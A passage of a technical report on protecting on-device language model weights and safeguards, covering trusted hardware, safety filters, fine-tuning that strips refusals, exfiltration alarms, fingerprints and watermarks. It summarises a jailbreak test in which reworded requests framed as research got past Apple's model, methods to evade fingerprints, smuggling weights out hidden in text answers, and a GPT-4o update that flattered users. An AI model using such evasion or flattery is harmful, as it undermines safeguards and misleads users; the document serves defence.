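| Confidential GPUs | None | Available only in servers |

Most people already own a phone with TrustZone, but third-party developers have limited access to its secure world (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, *Complementing Confidential Computing Environment for Applications on Arm CCA*). Manufacturers have a good reason to restrict access. As Kuhne and colleagues point out, code in the secure world can access the normal world that runs Android, so a flaw in one company's model software could endanger the whole phone. TZ-LLM and FlexServe are therefore more realistic for a phone maker protecting its own model than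 for an app developer.

Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture is meant to give other companies' software a protected area separate from both the normal and secure worlds. The TZ-LLM paper noted in late 2025 that phones didn't yet have the hardware for this kind of confidential virtual machine.

Intel began dropping SGX from its consumer processors in 2021 and kept it for servers. This raises a question about SecureInfer's timings, because the paper lists a consumer processor from 2023, the Core i9-14900KF, as the one used. Apple's devices have a Secure Enclave that protects keys and fingerprint or face data, but app developers can't run their own models in it.

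A vendor that uses any of this hardware also has to decide what to do about devices without it. An attacker can choose an unprotected device, so the vendor has to either withhold the weights from all such devices and lose those customers, or give those customers a different model.

### What side channels leave open

A TEE hides the contents of memory, but the operating system may still detect how much memory the model uses, how long each step takes and when the NPU sends an interrupt. Every design for phones and home computers described here excludes at least some attacks that use this information from its security claims.

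TZ-LLM exposes the size of each table of weights and the duration of each NPU job to the normal operating system. ASGARD reveals when the NPU reaches an operation it can't perform, because Android handles the signal first. This information can help an attacker work out the model's structure, but it doesn't directly reveal the weights. For a model based on a published one, the structure is often public anyway.

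Other side channels can reveal weights. Zhou and colleagues list several earlier attacks on neural networks, including DeepSteal, which disturbed neighbouring memory cells, and Hermes, which analysed the traffic between a computer and its GPU. Another, HyperTheft, targeted networks in TEEs by watching their encrypted memory. In some TEEs, the same data at the same address always looks the same when encrypted, so an observer can tell when a value repeats without being able to read it.

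TZ-LLM (2025) reports no known public case in which a side channel revealed the weights of a language model on a user's device. This is only mildly reassuring, since few devices run language models in protected hardware and attackers usually have easier options. A language model also has far more weights to recover than the small networks in earlier research, although an attacker who wants only a secret adapter needs to recover far fewer.

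Confidential GPUs encrypt the traffic that attacks like Hermes rely on. NVIDIA also turns off precise timers and detailed performance measurements in confidential mode because they could leak information. TZ-LLM could load dummy data and run dummy calculations to hide the real sizes and times, but this would use more memory and battery power.

TrustZone and pKVM don't encrypt what is in memory, so an owner who can read the memory chips directly can bypass them. Arm's newer architecture could prevent this on future phones by encrypting memory, but the phones people already own would remain exposed. A vendor that keeps supporting those phones has to accept that a well-equipped owner may be able to copy the weights.

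## Placing safety checks so that copied weights do not escape them

A safety filter blocks or alters harmful inputs or outputs. It is separate from the main model, so copying the model's weights into other software does not copy the filter. Safeguards built into the weights are copied with them, although further training can weaken many of these safeguards.

### The path of a request

In a typical product, a request takes this path:

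application → input filter → model → output filter → application

The input filter can block the prompt before the model runs. If the prompt gets through, the model may still refuse, because its developer trained it to decline certain requests. If the model answers, the output filter can withhold the answer.

With copied weights in other software, the path is shorter:

other software → model → other software

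| Part of the original product | In the copy |
|---|---|
| Input and output filters | Missing |
| Instructions that the product adds to each prompt | Missing, unless the person copies them too |
| Refusals trained into the base model | Present, until someone changes the weights |
| Safety training in an adapter | Present only if the person also copies the adapter |
| Dangerous knowledge that the model never learned | Still missing, unless someone adds it by further training or in the prompt |

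Chrome, for example, stores Gemini Nano's instructions for summarising text in a separate file from the weights, according to *Looking Inside Chromium’s On-Device AI Stack* (2026), an article by Island, which makes a browser for businesses. Someone who took only the weights file, weights.bin, would not get those instructions.

### Chrome's text-safety model

Chrome can check requests and answers with a second, separate model. Chromium's *text safety model metadata.proto* (2023), a file that defines the format of the safety settings, provides for three checks:

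1. **The request.** Before Gemini Nano runs, Chrome gives the user's request to the safety model, which returns a score for each of several categories, such as toxicity, sexual content or health. If a score reaches the threshold for its category, Chrome blocks the request.
2. **The raw output.** Chrome checks the text that Gemini Nano produces.
3. **The response.** Chrome converts the output into the form that the feature needs and checks it again, this time with the request as context.

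The context matters because an answer can look harmless by itself. "Yes, you can stop today" is fine if the user asked about a language course, but not if they asked about their heart medicine.

Each feature can have its own thresholds and list of permitted languages. The language check probably exists because a safety model's scores are unreliable for languages it wasn't trained on.

Filtering also affects how quickly users see an answer. By default, Chrome holds back the text until the answer is complete and has passed the checks. A feature can instead check unfinished text at regular intervals. If the model writes 40 tokens a second and the feature checks every 20 tokens, the user would see new text every half second, but the safety model would run many times for a long answer.

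These settings define what Chrome can do but don't show which thresholds Google uses. Some features also may not use the safety model even when it is on the machine. Chromium's *Allow text safety requirement to be configurable per feature*, a change to the browser's code, replaced a general requirement with a separate one for each feature. Chromium's *on device model execution config.proto* (2024) includes a setting that lets a feature skip the check if nobody has configured one for it.

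A website can't turn off the safety checks in features that use them, because the Prompt API gives pages no function for doing so. But the device owner, or another program that copies weights.bin, can run the model without the checks.

### Apple's two layers

Apple places safeguards around its on-device model and inside it. Apps reach the model through a framework with built-in guardrails that check the input and output, using separate models Apple trained to intercept harmful prompts. Apple also removes some unsafe material from its training data, trains the main model to behave safely, and includes safety examples when it trains adapters for particular features. A copy of the base weights would therefore keep some of Apple's safety work but lose the guardrails and anything trained only into an adapter.

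Developers can sometimes see the two layers separately. One reported on Apple's forum that a health app, which summarised users' own glucose and menstrual cycle data, stopped working in a test version of iOS 27. When the developer switched to a more permissive guardrail setting that Apple offers for rewriting text, the prompts passed the guardrails, but the model itself still refused to answer. This is one person's account of unfinished software, but it fits Apple's description of its design.

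The Taiwanese security company CyCraft tested the two layers together on a test version of macOS in June 2025. *A First Look* (CyCraft, 2025) reports that Apple's system scored 99.5% for resistance to 2,280 prompts designed to make a model give harmful answers. Meta's Llama 3.2, a model of similar size without Apple's guardrails, scored 92.9%. Apple's guardrails stopped most of the prompts before the model produced anything, so the result is strong evidence that the guardrails work but only weak evidence about how a bare copy of the weights would behave.

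Attacks worked better when the attacker kept rewording the request. CyCraft took 50 harmful requests and had another AI model reword each one repeatedly in response to the Apple model's answers. Thirteen of the 50 produced technically detailed replies that CyCraft's reviewers considered potentially useful to an attacker. These requests usually succeeded because their final wording presented them as research or a simulation.

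In 2025, someone decrypted and published the filter files that Apple stores on its devices. Vendors should therefore expect that attackers can study any filter they ship, and should not depend on keeping its rules secret.

### What filters cost ordinary users

Google strongly recommends that developers use safety classifiers, but warns that the classifiers sometimes block harmless content and miss harmful content, and that applications must handle blocked answers.

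A safety filter can easily block more harmless prompts than harmful ones. Suppose 1% of prompts are harmful, and a filter blocks 95% of those and 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 prompts, it blocks 95 harmful ones and 495 harmless ones, so about 84% of its blocks are mistakes.

Apple's guardrails blocked harmless prompts during testing in 2025. In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, a thread on Apple's forum, one developer reported that they blocked more than half of the prompts for a camping assistant, including questions about where to put a tent. Another found that they blocked questions about the capital of France but allowed the same question about Gondor, a fictional country. The next test version fixed the problem with capitals. An Apple employee apologised for the false alarms and suggested the permissive setting for tasks such as summarising news.

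The problem persists in iOS 27, where a developer reports in *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data* that a harmless sporting name triggered the guardrail. It also extends beyond Apple and local models. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, compared the filters of hosted AI platforms and found that they often mistook harmless code-review requests for attacks.

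A filter that is too strict can also make people less safe. One developer in the forum thread considered switching to a downloaded model whenever Apple's guardrails blocked a request. If that model had no filter, the most sensitive prompts would have gone unfiltered.

### Four places for a safeguard

| Place | Who can bypass it | Main cost | What it does for ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote service that also runs the model | Nobody can remove it from their own device, but a website, program or user with access can try prompts that fool it | Computing, a constant connection and less privacy | Blocks harmful content, and improves without an update on the device |
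| Local interface | The device owner, and any program that can copy the weights; websites can only try to fool it | Memory, delay and false alarms | Covers every application that uses the interface |
| Application | The same people and programs, plus any program or website that can reach the interface directly | Each developer has to build and maintain it | Can suit the application's purpose and audience |
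| Weights | Anyone who can copy and retrain them; websites and other users can only try to fool the model | Training, mistaken refusals and sometimes lost ability | Works offline and in any software |

The difference between the second and third places matters on desktop computers. If a note-taking application filters its own prompts but uses an ordinary Ollama server, a game on the same machine can send prompts straight to the server and avoid the filter. A filter in the server would apply to both. The application's filter is still useful because its developer knows more about the users. For example, a children's story app can block subjects that a medical app has to discuss.

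A remote service also lets the vendor undo a mistake. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI returned to the previous version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an April 2025 update made the model flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which has published weights and which people download more than 3 million times a month.

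Moving a filter to a server doesn't make the model safer. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes the filters for its hosted Gemini models as a barrier that doesn't directly influence the model's behaviour. These filters work because customers can reach the model only through them.

A remote check does little to protect a model that runs locally, because someone with a copy of the weights can leave out the request to the server. Chrome's code allows for such a check, in which the browser sends the server the text and the address of the page it came from (Chromium, *text safety.proto*, 2024). This somewhat reduces the user's privacy and requires a connection, both of which local models are supposed to avoid.

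The vendor can make a remote check unavoidable only by keeping something the model needs on the server. It could run some of the model's layers there, for example, but the device and the server would then have to exchange data for every token, which slows the model down. Casper and colleagues warn that attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden parts of a model, and that nobody yet understands how much of a large model a vendor would need to hide.

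A vendor that already runs its model in a TEE can also put the filter there. The device owner could then use the model only through the filter, as long as the TEE remained secure. However, a safety model needs memory, and protected memory is already scarce on phones.

### How well refusals survive further training

Near the end of training, developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests by showing it examples with suitable replies. This changes how the model responds, but the knowledge needed to answer those requests usually remains in the weights. People can sometimes draw it out with unusual prompts, and someone who has the weights can also train the model further so that it stops refusing.

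In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured how much protection refusals give in this situation. They tested 21 published models with up to 8 billion weights, which is small enough for many laptops and some phones. They tampered with each model in nine ways and tried 40 settings for each. They scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that were more compliant, specific and convincing. They counted only tampered models that kept at least 90% of their original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

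Every model scored above 0.74 for harmfulness. Those with 7 or 8 billion weights and no special defences scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Smaller tests on models with 32 and 70 billion weights gave similar results, so a larger model would probably not refuse more strongly.

Training on harmless material also weakened refusals. After such training, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights had an average harmfulness score of 0.35, compared with 0.85 after malicious training. Someone who tunes a model on their own emails could make it less safe without meaning to. A filter outside the weights is especially valuable for these users because the tuning doesn't change it.

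#### Attempts to make refusals last

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make a model keep its safeguards when someone trains it further. Some methods simulate an attack during training and reward the model for withstanding it.

The results so far are poor. A method called TAR reduced the Llama model's worst harmfulness score by 0.12. But even before any tampering, the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the ordinary version. Part of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, but the model also got more questions wrong.

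Some defences worked better against a mild attack, in which only 2% of the training examples were harmful and training was short. With carefully chosen settings, a method called Booster cut one model's score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, the defences that Hossain and colleagues tuned this way all left scores of at least 0.82. Such methods may help when a few harmful examples get into a user's training data by accident, but they don't stop someone who is trying to remove the safeguards.

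Claims about new methods need caution because developers often test their own methods too gently. Casper and colleagues note that papers commonly report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, each a round of small changes to the weights. When other researchers test the same kinds of defence, the best ones survive only several hundred steps. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) also addresses how these defences weaken as training continues. Even thousands of steps can take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so a defence that lasts ten times as long may barely inconvenience an attacker.

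### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A model can't reveal knowledge that it never learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens of text. They wanted the models to know little about biological threats but as much as usual about everything else.

Their filter for the training data had two stages. The first searched each document for listed terms associated with biological threats. Over 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. The second stage used a small language model to examine the rest and remove only those that seemed to contain the unwanted knowledge. Because it examined so few documents, the second stage used less than 1% as much computing as training the model. A stricter version skipped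 the second stage and removed every document with two or more listed terms, which was between 8% and 9% of the total.

The filtered models did much worse on questions about biological threats but showed no apparent loss of other abilities. The researchers then trained them further on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text for 10,000 steps, which took about 17 hours on two data-centre GPUs. The models still resisted learning the material, and they withstood more than ten times as much training as models with earlier defences. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back either.

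Seventeen hours is still not long for a determined attacker. O'Brien and colleagues argue that finding good training material would be harder. The research dataset they used, together with related datasets and tests, cost more than $200,000 to create, and its contents were fairly harmless. An attacker would need experts to assemble something more dangerous, although nobody has measured how much effort that would take.

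The filtering had three clear limits:

- **Knowledge in the prompt.** The filtered models could answer questions about biological threats when the researchers included the relevant scientific abstract. A second method, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful subjects and prevented this. But no combination of defences held when the researchers both trained the model further and gave it the text. On the other hand, someone who can already find the right text may not need the model's help.
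- **Behaviour that needs little knowledge.** Filtering doesn't reliably prevent insults or a willingness to help with harmful requests. In some earlier experiments, models trained without toxic text were easier to manipulate, perhaps because a model has to recognise toxic language to avoid it.
- **Uncertain results in larger models.** The models in the experiment were less capable than other models of their size, and the researchers tested them mainly with multiple-choice questions. Casper and colleagues report that one version of filtering was ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss.

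Companies also have to filter training data before the main training, so filtering is mostly an option for those that train their own models. A company that adds an adapter to a public model gets whatever knowledge that model contains. The company can still choose a base model with less dangerous knowledge and leave such knowledge out of the adapter's training data.

### Judging a shipped model as if its weights were public

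The weakness of these safeguards suggests that vendors should judge a model's risks as if its weights were public before shipping it to users' devices. This means asking what people could do with the model if it had no filters and they could train it further. If the answer is unacceptable, the vendor has to remove the dangerous ability or keep the model on a server, because a better filter in the application doesn't solve the problem.

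The main argument for the rule is that the vendor can't recall even one leaked copy. Filters are still worthwhile because they protect people who use the browser normally. Chromium's guidelines, which assume that users can see the weights, tell developers to filter inappropriate output where possible.

Models small enough for a phone often add little risk, as with Gemini Nano and Google's free Gemma models. The rule allows for these cases, because a vendor can ship its own model if people could do the same harm with similar public ones.

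The objection fails when a small model has an unusual ability. For example, an adapter trained on a company's specialised laboratory records could contain more information about a dangerous procedure than a much larger general model. Some kinds of misuse require no expert knowledge. Many image models run on a home computer, and Casper and colleagues report that modified versions of openly published ones have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

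A second objection is that filters prevent most casual misuse, since few people will copy weights and set up other software to avoid a refusal. CyCraft's first test supports this, which is a good reason to keep the filters. But it doesn't justify counting them when estimating the harm from a leaked copy, because the people who would use that copy are the ones the filters don't stop. One skilled person can also make an unfiltered copy easy for others to use. Casper and colleagues note that people have already fine-tuned thousands of published text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

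The rule can still be too strict. A supplier that sends weights only to a few businesses with well-protected hardware has a much lower risk of a leak than a company with millions of customers. If that supplier treated its weights as public, it might leave out abilities those businesses need. It can reasonably take the lower risk into account for moderate harms, such as answers that break its content policy. But for a model that could help someone cause mass casualties, even a small chance of an irreversible leak may be too much.

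Few developers test their models this way, even when they publish the weights. Casper and colleagues found only one leading open model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported training it for harmful purposes before release to see what it could do. A vendor that expects its weights to stay secret has even less reason to run such a test, but without one it doesn't know how much harm a leak could cause.

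## Testing the protections and responding to a leak

A vendor or user can test many of these protections in an afternoon, because most tests only involve sending a request to the server or trying to open a file. People should run these tests only on software they own or have permission to test.

### A test plan

| Test | Expected result | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Send the server a request with an unfamiliar name in the Host header | The server rejects it | A website may be able to control the server through DNS rebinding |
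| Send a POST request with an unfamiliar website in the Origin header | The server rejects it and doesn't carry out the command | Any page the user visits may be able to give the server commands |
| Connect from another machine | The connection fails, or the server demands a token if the owner wants remote access | Anyone on the network, or possibly the internet, can use the model |
| Open the weight file from another account | The operating system refuses | Programs under other accounts can copy the file |
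| Open the weight file from another program under the user's account | The operating system refuses, provided the server has its own account or the app has a sandbox | Any program the user runs can copy the file, so only encryption still protects the weights |
| Ask the server to export a model without permission | The server refuses, and nothing arrives at the destination | An attacker can get the weights without opening the file |

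The tester should first confirm that an ordinary request works, because a server that is switched off would pass most of these tests.

The tester should check the command's effect as well as the server's reply, because the server may have carried out the command regardless of what it replied. For the Origin test, the tester can ask the server to delete a dummy model and then check whether the model is still there. Using a dummy model in the export test also ensures that a failure sends out nothing secret. The tester should repeat the Host and Origin tests for every function, in case the developer protected chat but forgot model management.

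The test from another machine should cover every port. Censys' *Ollama Drama* reports that over 25% of the exposed Ollama servers it found were not on the default port. Companies can also use a ready-made check in Tenable's Nessus scanner, which looks for Ollama servers open to the network. Tenable's *Ollama の認証されていないアクセス* (2026) describes the check, rates the problem as critical, and lists the theft of fine-tuned models among the possible results.

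A server that passes all six tests may still have a flaw that lets an attacker run code inside it. The tests also don't cover attacks by the device owner, so a vendor that relies on a TEE should try to read the model's memory as an administrator.

### When to test again

Test results apply only to the settings at the time. The tester should repeat the tests after updating the server, the operating system or the browser, and after adding a container, a tunnel or an AI agent tool, since these can change network settings without the user's knowledge. For example, installing NVIDIA's NemoClaw exposed Ollama to the network and switched off its Host check.

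Few users will remember to run these tests by hand. A vendor can have its software run the Host, Origin and export tests each time it starts, and block the model from loading if any test fails. The connection test needs a second machine, so a company could schedule it from elsewhere on its network.

### What to log

A useful log for a local model server includes:

- the time, function, model name, Host header and Origin header of each request, and the account that sent it if the system provides this
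- requests that the server refused
- the destination and size of every upload
- changes to the network settings, the list of allowed origins and the installed models
- any program other than the server that opens the weight file.

The last item has to come from the operating system. Linux and Windows can both record who opens a particular file, but an administrator has to turn this on. Backup and antivirus programs will also appear in the record because they routinely read the file.

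The log should leave out prompts, answers and access tokens, because they would make the log worth stealing. It should also be stored where the server's account can't change or delete it, so an intruder who takes over the server can't remove the evidence.

### Noticing a copy in progress

Suppose a server runs under its own account, holds one secret model in a 4-gigabyte file and answers only applications on the same machine. Its answers travel over the loopback address, so the account should send almost nothing to other machines. An administrator could set one alarm at 40 megabytes of outbound traffic in a day, which is 1% of the file's size, and another at 100 megabytes in a month. The count should exclude the short confirmations the machine sends while downloading a model, because they can add up to tens of megabytes.

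The thresholds have to be far below the size of the file because a thief can compress the weights first. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* reports compressing a model with 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits per weight. After further training to repair the damage, the model scored 54.9% on MMLU, compared with 56.5% originally. At that rate, a 4-gigabyte file would shrink to about 290 megabytes if it used 16 bits per weight, or about 1.15 gigabytes if it already used 4. A thief who sent 290 megabytes slowly enough to avoid the daily alarm would still set off the monthly one. If the secret is a 160-megabyte adapter, the thresholds have to be much lower.

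The alarm should also block the account's traffic automatically. At 20 megabits a second, the server would send 40 megabytes in 16 seconds and could send the rest of the file before anyone read a warning.

Data centres have more time. The compression paper estimates how long a thief would need to smuggle out a model with 1.8 trillion weights by hiding the data in ordinary text answers:

days needed = compressed size ÷ (data sent to each user per day × number of accounts the thief controls × share of the data that can hide weights)

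With 240,000 bits per user per day, 200,000 accounts and a share of one tenth, stealing the full model would take 6,000 days. Compressing it to 1/32 of its size would reduce this to about 188 days. If the company had a 0.1% chance of noticing the theft each day, the thief would succeed about 83% of the time with the compressed model, but less than 1% without compression.

Companies that run models on their own servers can check the models' answers for hidden data. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) tested an alarm that accumulates statistical evidence over many answers. The alarm caught every simulated attacker who didn't know the random seed behind the model's choice of words, usually within 15 answers, and it never went off on the normal traffic set aside for testing. A simpler alarm often went off by mistake. Attackers who knew the seed were harder to catch, especially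 with some models. This method offers little protection on a laptop, where a malicious program can send the weights file directly.

A traffic limit on the server's account also doesn't catch a program that reads the file itself and sends it over its own connection, and that upload may be hard to distinguish from a cloud backup or video call. Copying the file to a USB drive produces no network traffic. In these cases, the record of who opened the file is more useful.

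### Why the vendor usually sees none of this

These logs and alarms are on the customer's machine, and the customer decides who else can see them. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* makes a similar point about open Ollama servers, which lack the central monitoring of a hosted service.

A vendor with millions of ordinary users will probably learn of a theft only when someone publishes the model. The vendor could have its software report suspicious events, but many customers would object because a detailed report would reveal when and how they use a model they may have chosen for privacy. A device owner who wanted to copy the weights could also block the reports, which would stop anyway whenever the machine was offline. A business customer, however, can agree by contract to share its logs.

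Large AI companies have had models leak. In 2024, an anonymous user posted a model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face. It turned out to be a private model that the French company Mistral had shared with early customers. Mistral blamed the leak on an employee of one of those customers.

### Showing that a model found elsewhere is a copy

The simplest evidence of a leak is a file on a public site with the same SHA-256 hash as the vendor's, which means the two files are identical for all practical purposes. But changing a single byte produces a different hash. If each weight table is hashed separately, the hashes still match after edits to the file's description, but not after quantisation or fine-tuning, which change the tables themselves.

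A fingerprint is a pattern in a model's weights or behaviour that may survive such changes. He, Chen and colleagues calculate one from the weights alone in *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026). For each layer, they measure whether the effect of one weight table is concentrated in a few directions or spread over many. They average the results within each of eight sections of the model, then compare the eight averages with another model's to get a similarity score between 0 and 1. *TokenPrint* (2026) describes a fingerprint that measures the overlap between models' tokens.

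If the suspect model is behind someone else's service, the owner can only compare its behaviour with the original's. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, search for about 300 prompts for which the original model slightly prefers to begin its answer with one particular word over another. A copy should have mostly the same preferences. Preparing the prompts takes about 60 hours on one GPU. It doesn't change the model, so the method works even for models the vendor has already shipped.

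*The Shape of Ownership* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead describes PROSE, a method that trains the model before release to use certain sentence structures in its conclusions on one subject, such as mathematics. The owner later asks the suspect model 100 ordinary questions on that subject and counts how often the structures appear.

| Method | After fine-tuning | After quantisation | False positives |
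|---|---|---|---|
| File hash | Fails | Fails | Practically none |
| He and colleagues | Similarity of at least 0.97 | 0.93 at 4 bits, 0.91 at 8 bits | 4 of 90 unrelated pairs, with a threshold of 0.9 |
| *TokenPrint* | About 0.39 between models fine-tuned from the same base | 0.82–0.85 at 4 bits, 0.92 at 8 bits | No rate given; different models scored up to 0.81 |
| Hu and colleagues, from text answers only | Detected 87–96% of copies | Detected 81–98% of copies | At most 1.5% |
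| Sun and colleagues | Detected after all four kinds tested | Detected in all six tests | None in three unmarked models |

False-positive rates matter most when an owner searches for copies. At a rate of 4 in 90, a search would wrongly flag about 440 of 10,000 unrelated models. The threshold also missed 3 of the 30 related pairs. This kind of fingerprint is therefore better for choosing models to examine more closely than for accusing anyone. PROSE has a better record, but its test included only three unmarked models, which is too few to establish a low false-positive rate.

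Older behaviour tests are less reliable. When Hu and colleagues tested a method called TRAP on versions of Llama 3, it wrongly matched 50% of fine-tuned models and 59% of quantised ones from other families. Sun and colleagues compared PROSE with five earlier methods. All five survived 8-bit quantisation, but only one survived all four kinds of fine-tuning. PROSE could also identify a surrogate model, even when only 5% of the surrogate's training examples were about the marked subject. The earlier methods all failed this test.

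#### When both models come from the same public base

Many vendors fine-tune a public model, so a fingerprint may show only that the suspect model has the same base. In results from He and colleagues, Hermes-3 and Aloe-Beta, which different developers fine-tuned from Llama 3.1, had a similarity of 0.9999, although neither is a copy of the other. Hu and colleagues' false-positive rate doesn't cover this problem, because their unrelated examples were models from other bases.

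Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) examined more than 110 pairs of models in *Who Built This Model?* and found that existing weight fingerprints are good for detecting when two models share a base model. They propose also comparing the main directions in the weight matrices, which can reveal differences in later training. A vendor that only needs to protect its fine-tuning needs this finer comparison, or a watermark it added itself.

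#### Attempts to avoid detection

Most of these tests involve ordinary changes to a model, but a thief may try to remove the evidence. He et al. made targeted changes that reduced their fingerprint's similarity to 0.89, just below the 0.9 threshold, while making the model only about 3% worse at predicting text. However, they had set that threshold with a slightly different version of the method. Someone who knows the prompts used in Hu et al.'s method can train a copy to avoid detection completely, so the owner should keep them private.

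A company that runs a stolen model can also filter the questions and answers. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) found that a hostile host could evade ten recent behaviour fingerprints, most of them completely, while keeping the model useful. If the copy is public, the owner can download it and test it without the host's filters.

#### Watermarks that identify the leaked copy

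A watermark can also record where a particular copy came from. The compression paper describes hiding a 128-bit message in one layer of a model to record the time and place of the copy. Adding the message took 0.1 seconds, and the researchers recovered all of it after fine-tuning the model on 1.2 million tokens. They didn't test deliberate attempts to remove it.

*Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) describes a watermark for vendors with many business customers. It works for models that send each token through only a few of their many groups of weights, called experts. The vendor trains a set of small adapters once, then merges a different combination into each customer's copy. A secret phrase makes the model choose certain experts, and those choices reveal the customer's code. The vendor could identify the customer with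 up to 100% accuracy from the weights and at least 98.8% from the model's output probabilities. The code can also survive when several customers average their copies to hide where the merged model came from, up to a number of customers that depends on the vendor's settings.

Fine-tuning generally weakens watermarks more than quantisation does. *OpenStamp* (2026) tested watermarks in the text a model writes. With the detector set to allow 1% false positives, all of them weakened as Llama 2 was fine-tuned on up to 60 million tokens, but quantisation had little effect. In *LineageMark*, Zhang, Xu and Zhu (2026) spread each bit of a watermark over many weights and report that the watermark withstands repeated fine-tuning, quantisation and pruning (removing some of the weights).

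Giving every customer a different file makes distribution more expensive, and the vendor has to keep a record of each one. The watermark identifies only the machine or account that received the copy. The customer may be innocent, because a malicious program could have stolen the file from their laptop.

### What AttestLLM verifies

Watermarks can also control which model a device may run. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for hardware makers who worry that a reseller might replace a device's approved model with another.

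The maker gives the model a secret signature that appears in the output of every layer. After every 100 tokens the model generates, a protected area on the device copies in a few randomly chosen layers, runs each one on a stored test input, and checks the signature. If any check fails, it blocks the model.

The researchers tested six models with 1 to 15 billion weights, at 4 and 8 bits per weight. Every layer of the approved models passed the checks, and every layer of the unmarked versions failed. The checks added about 9% to the time per token at 4 bits and 8% at 8 bits. The paper compares this with running the whole model in protected memory piece by piece, which added 473% and 626%, but the comparison is weak because newer designs such as TZ-LLM are much faster.

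Checking only a few layers works because the system repeats the check often. If someone replaces 4 of a model's 36 layers and each check covers 4, one check has about a 61% chance of missing the change. Ten checks, enough to cover a 1,000-token answer, have only a 0.7% chance of all missing it.

AttestLLM doesn't stop anyone from copying the weights, and a copy on another computer runs without the checks. The design also relies on the operating system being secure, so it doesn't protect against a device owner who has taken control of the operating system. A vendor could use AttestLLM to keep unapproved models off its devices, but would still need other measures to keep its own model secret.

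### Responding to a leak

A vendor should write its response plan before it needs one. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends an established procedure and a quick way to revoke access. For a model on users' machines, the main steps are:

1. **Find and close the route.** The vendor should save the logs before installing any fix, because an update may erase evidence. A hash or watermark can show which version or customer the copy came from. The six tests can then help show whether the weights left through the file or the local interface. The vendor should also check its own download server and staff accounts.
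2. **Change keys and tokens.** This includes decryption keys, access tokens, download links and any other secrets that were in the server's memory. New keys are of little use while the route is still open, since the attacker can take those too.
3. **Ship a new version.** An update can close the route on customers' machines, but encrypting the same weights again doesn't make them secret. If the vendor wants a secret model again, it has to train new weights and keep them off devices that can't install the fix.
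4. **Seek removal of public copies.** The vendor can send the hosting site its evidence and ask it to block files with the same hash. Removal makes the model harder to find, but someone can upload a slightly altered file or share it without a central host. In 2023, Meta's first LLaMA model, which was only for approved researchers, appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent within days.
5. **Reassess the safety consequences.** A vendor that judged the model as if its weights were public before shipping already has an estimate of the possible harm. It should check whether new tools or training methods have made the model more dangerous since then. If the model learned from private records, the vendor should treat the leak as a leak of those records and warn the people in them.

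The owner of a private fine-tune can follow the same steps on a smaller scale. They should start by disconnecting the machine from the network, in case the upload is still running.

None of these steps disables a working copy that someone already has, because the copy can run without contacting the vendor. Changing a key doesn't affect weights that the thief has already decrypted, and an update reaches only machines that still use the vendor's software. But if the thief took only an encrypted file, the vendor can keep it unreadable by withdrawing the key before the thief gets it, provided that nobody extracts the same key from another customer's device.
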